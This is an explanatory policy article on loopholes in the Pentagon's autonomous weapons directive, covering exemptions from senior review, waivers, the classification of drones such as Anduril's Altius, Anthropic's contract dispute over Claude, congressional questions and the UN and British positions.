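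A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from this senior review but still needs testing and a legal review. The armed services must have lawyers check every purchase or modification, in either category, against domestic and international law. Because the lawyers check whether a weapon is lawful rather than whether it is labelled correctly, a lawful autonomous weapon mislabelled as semi-autonomous could pass.

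Horowitz told Schneider that the directive governs only how the department develops and fields weapons, and that other policies, tied to the law of war, determine whether a person is really involved in a decision to use force. If so, wrongly labelling a weapon semi-autonomous does not reduce the commander's responsibility for a strike. But it can mean that nobody outside the programme reviews the weapon's targeting before it is used.

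### The flow chart and the written exemption

The directive includes a flow chart to help officials work out whether a weapon needs senior review. The chart applies to any new or modified weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, and a "yes" to any one of its questions is enough for the weapon to avoid the review.

| Question in the flow chart | A weapon that would qualify |
|---|---|
| Does an earlier senior approval cover it, or is it "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous? | A missile that crews fire at a chosen frigate |
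| Does it defend crewed platforms or installations against sudden or massed attacks, under supervision, by engaging objects? | A warship's automatic guns |
| Does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, under supervision, by engaging objects? | The same guns on an uncrewed boat |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects? | A jammer that disables drones |

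If all four answers are "no", the weapon goes to the senior officials for approval. If they refuse, the department may not develop or field it.

The chart doesn't specify who answers the questions. The services must submit any autonomous weapon "for which approval is required", so in practice they seem to make the first judgment. A working group of officials can advise the services, but only when the services ask. Human Rights Watch called for more clarity about who is responsible for deciding that a weapon needs review.

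The main safeguard is a written determination that a weapon qualifies for an exemption. The under secretary for acquisition must make sure that the department's procurement guidance requires one for every exempt weapon. Officials should write it before formal development and again before fielding, which gives investigators a claim to compare with the weapon later. However, the directive doesn't specify who signs the determination or what evidence it must contain, and it doesn't require anyone to send it to the under secretary for policy. The office that wants the weapon could therefore write the determination itself, and nobody else might read it.

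A manager with a deadline has an obvious reason to prefer the semi-autonomous label. This can have a good effect if she leaves out a function that would let the drone attack alone, but she may instead keep the function and describe it differently. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, thought the clearer procedure of 2023 might reduce the fear of review. He told Breaking Defense that it was meant "to give a green light to commanders and project managers", because they would know which criteria they had to satisfy.

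### A weapon that fits both definitions

The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what it "is intended" to do. A drone fits both definitions if it can choose its own targets but the department intends to use it only with an operator's approval.

An exempt semi-autonomous weapon must not have an autonomous mode, but this rule only partly resolves the overlap because it covers only modes intended to function autonomously. The flow chart's test is even looser because it is based only on intended use.

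There is a good reason not to classify weapons by capability alone. The Harpoon that hit an Indian freighter in 1988 could find and strike a ship that nobody had chosen. If that ability made a missile autonomous, nearly every homing missile would need senior review, and reviewers would have less time for weapons that are meant to choose targets.

Testers can find out whether a drone is able to attack without approval, but not whether the department intends to let it. They would have to infer that from sources such as training manuals, default settings and what crews practise in exercises, all of which are stronger evidence than a signed statement of intent.

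### Anduril's Altius

The Altius 600 and 700 drones show that a weapon's classification, and so whether it needs senior review, can depend on its declared use. Just Security reports that, when connected to Anduril's Lattice software, the drones can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. Anduril has marketed the Altius as having an "operator on the loop", who supervises the drone and can intervene while it carries out the whole mission. Used this way, it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and it would need senior review for an attacking role.

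However, the chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must decide whether to attack each target, which would make the same drone semi-autonomous. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on "the choice to let it do so". Most of the evidence about the Altius comes from its manufacturer, so it doesn't establish how the Pentagon classified the drone.

Whether a drone of this kind counts as semi-autonomous should depend on what prevents it from attacking on its own. The directive doesn't go into this much detail, but its wording gives some indication.

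| What prevents an attack without approval | What would remove the barrier | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| The software has no such function | A new version of the software | Semi-autonomous |
| The manufacturer has locked the function | A code or an update | Semi-autonomous, if nobody plans to unlock it |
| Orders forbid the crew to use a setting | One tap on a screen | Doubtful |
| Nothing, because crews train to use the setting in some situations | An order | Autonomous |

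The last drone has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. The directive explicitly requires senior review for such weapons, even if crews will use the autonomous mode only once a year, unless that mode falls under one of the other exemptions, as it does for a warship's defensive guns.

The third drone is harder to classify. Its makers can say that nobody intends crews to use the setting, but they should then have to explain why crews have it. If an operator can switch on a mode in seconds, it is safest to assume that somebody eventually will. The department could adopt that assumption by asking whether a crew can turn off the approval step in the field, which would not send ordinary missiles to review.

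### Changing the weapon later

Weapons sometimes change after officials approve them. Human Rights Watch cites criticism that early armed drones did not get proper review because the military had first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

Suppose the army's drone enters service with an approval step, and a year later an enemy starts to jam its radio link. A commander wants to let it attack without that step. The directive bars her from using or modifying the drone outside its category without senior approval, but it relies on combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or of a particular kind, to enforce this rule. She may be one of them. If she doesn't ask for approval, the senior officials may learn of the change only after something has gone wrong.

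The manufacturer might instead make the change in a software update. An update that turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one requires the full review, unless another exemption applies. Testers might notice the change, because after a weapon's initial operational tests they have to look for new operating states in its software. But their task is to confirm that an update hasn't degraded critical safety features, and the directive doesn't tell them to report a new autonomous mode to the policy office. If their earlier tests covered a locked function, unlocking it might not count as a new state.

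An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. A semi-autonomous weapon stays exempt from senior review after such changes, as long as an operator still selects every target. The army could replace the drone's image recognition and move the drone from a desert to a city, which would greatly increase the risk of striking the wrong lorry. It would have to test the drone again, but the senior officials would not review the changes.

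### The waiver

Any of the four reviewing officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts, or require the department to announce one. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the department must still test the weapon and have lawyers examine it.

A fleet losing ships to a new kind of drone can't wait months for signatures, and the deputy secretary, who can waive the review, is senior enough to answer for the risk. But Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes. Engineers are also likely to have had little time to test a weapon that is needed urgently. If the waiver expired after six months unless reviewers had approved the weapon by then, the military could respond to the emergency without permanently skipping the review.

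### What is public about past reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or some had received waivers. The first explanation could mean that developers had proposed no weapons that needed review, or that they had labelled some weapons semi-autonomous too readily.

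The Pentagon has since become less forthcoming. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* describes months of questions in 2023 and a spokesperson who would not discuss the review of "any particular weapon system" or say why. That August, a senior defence expert told the outlet that the department had "started that process" but that the details were classified. This suggests at least one review had begun, though he may have meant only that officials had set up the new procedure.

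In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the Pentagon as sharing little information. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, and no direct statement that it hadn't.

Secrecy about a particular weapon is defensible. If the Pentagon confirmed that a missile had passed senior review, an enemy would learn that the missile could probably choose targets for itself, and that jamming its communications link might not stop it.

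Totals would reveal much less. The department could publish how many weapons it had reviewed, rejected, exempted as semi-autonomous and fielded under a waiver. It already published one such total, zero, in 2019. If it reported 200 exemptions and no reviews, Congress would have good reason to examine a sample of them.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic, whose language model Claude the military used in Maven, refused to drop contract terms that barred the model's use for lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, ordered the department to remove it, and barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work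 for the department.

Anthropic refused only some military uses of Claude. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), an account from a conservative website, the company allowed its use for weapons development, intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

The best argument for Anthropic's limit is that the Pentagon's restrictions on autonomous weapons are largely its own policy. The department can rewrite the directive or waive the review, and a promise of "lawful" use would then permit whatever the new policy allowed. A contractual limit would still apply. The company may also know better than its customers where its model fails. Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic is probably right that large language models aren't ready for autonomous weapons, and that he could hardly imagine one passing the Pentagon's review.

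The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders can't plan operations with software whose maker may decide which operations it will support. If every supplier set its own limits, private companies would be restricting operations that elected governments and the law allow. RedState reports that after Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an overseas operation, officials began to doubt whether it would work as expected. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The June memorandum addresses the same worry by requiring that no company be able to disable or substantially change a fielded system without the government's approval.

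As far as Horowitz knew, the Pentagon wasn't trying to put Claude into autonomous weapons. The dispute was over a possible future request, so it is a poor test of either side's judgment about actual weapons.

The courts have so far dealt with a narrower issue. In August a federal judge in California rejected a separate designation of Anthropic under another law. On 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation discussed here. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, as the procurement law uses the word, by training it to refuse certain tasks, though he accepted that the company's intentions were noble. Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider, according to Varona (2026) in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is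 Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

Even a victory for Anthropic would leave the classification problem unsolved. Horowitz complains that nobody knows what the company means by "fully autonomous weapons". Anthropic permits Claude to rank targets in Maven when a person approves each one. If someone removed the approval step and connected the list to a drone, the same ranking would be part of an automated attack. Horowitz has some sympathy for a rule that keeps such models on remote servers, because an autonomous weapon generally can't rely on a data link. But a drone with a working link could still receive targets from a server without a person choosing them.

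Vinh Nguyen, a former responsible-AI chief at the National Security Agency, thinks Congress should set the limits for national security AI. Limits set by law would last longer than those in a contract, which binds a single supplier. When Anthropic held to its terms, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers.

### Senator Gallego's questions

On 12 June, a week after the presidential memorandum ordered the directive's update, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, sent Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June (Gallego, 2026). It is unclear whether Hegseth replied.

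Gallego's strongest point is that if a weapon killed civilians or friendly troops in an allied country, that country might restrict American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into making such a mistake. He asked whether the department had studied this risk, how it would prevent friendly fire, and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked about errors in software that recommends targets, which the directive may not cover.

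In the department's favour, Horowitz wrote that people already expected an update and that the pace of technology justified one. A revision could also make the text easier to understand. He added that the revision's value would depend on its contents.

Gallego didn't ask how many weapons the department had exempted from senior review, or who had checked the exemptions. The Senate's defence bill might help a little, because according to NOTUS it would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety testing. But if the duty to report depends on how the department itself labels a weapon, it might never report a mistake by a drone it had wrongly exempted.

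### A command built for speed

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to speed up the adoption of drones across the armed forces. In a letter of 19 October, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, its planners, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". They also wrote that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper".

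There is a good case for this. The Navy fielded the LRASM missile months before its dedicated operational tests began, so a completed approval process doesn't guarantee that a weapon has had a hard test. Soldiers who use a drone in exercises may discover a confusing screen that senior officials would never notice. Slow approval can also force troops to fight without a weapon that could have protected them.

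Combat performance is a less reliable measure of whether a weapon engages only the targets its operator selected. If a drone destroys a lorry 200 kilometres away and nobody examines the wreck, the strike may count as a success even if the operator had selected a different lorry.

Combat trials also can't replace the second senior review. The directive's definition of fielding excludes exercises and experiments but includes operational use of a prototype. The command could therefore test an autonomous drone in an exercise before the fielding review, but it would need approval or a waiver to use the drone in combat.

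A further difficulty is that the command might do two jobs that usually belong to different organisations. The services normally develop a weapon and claim the exemption, while commanders in the field have to keep its use within the exempt category. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", so it could do both, as Special Operations Command already can. Vincent reports that its planners were to discuss these powers with Congress by 31 December. The planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress didn't pass legislation.

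The department's approach to counter-drone weapons suggests what faster approval might look like. According to the announcement carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, officials must treat delay as an operational risk and explain any refusal in writing, and lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days. These rules make sense for a weapon that protects a base from drones. But if the department applied them to classification, officials would have to justify doubting that a drone was semi-autonomous and might have little to explain if they accepted the label.

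### The UN talks and British policy

International rules might provide an outside check, but none is close to being adopted. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties ended a review conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the states that opposed binding commitments. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of these states could have blocked a stronger mandate.

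Before the conference, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes the weapons under discussion as able to select and engage targets "without human intervention in those functions". Like the American definition of an autonomous weapon, this one is based on capability. States that adopted it would have to decide how to treat a drone that can attack alone but whose owner promises never to let it. Other governments would have little way to check that promise, but inspectors might need access to secret software to check the drone's capability. States would also have to decide whether an operator who selected a group of tanks an hour earlier had intervened in the selection of each tank.

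Britain joined the consensus in Geneva. Luke Pollard, the defence readiness minister, later told Parliament that humans must be involved in using weapons that detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. The Ministry of Defence calls this "context-appropriate human involvement" and says it does not intend to develop a fully autonomous weapon, Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports.

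The British wording doesn't require a person to choose each target. A commander who decides where and when to release a searching drone is involved in its use, and the ministry could argue that this is enough in an empty stretch of sea. But officials appear to have been working under a stricter rule. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says that in June officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. One official argued that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop".

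That argument is about military disadvantage, and it is strongest where jamming would leave British drones useless while enemy drones kept attacking. It doesn't show that the British drones would hit the right targets. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting ‘responsibly’ on military AI* reports that a House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. With a definition, Parliament could at least tell which weapons a change in the rules would affect.
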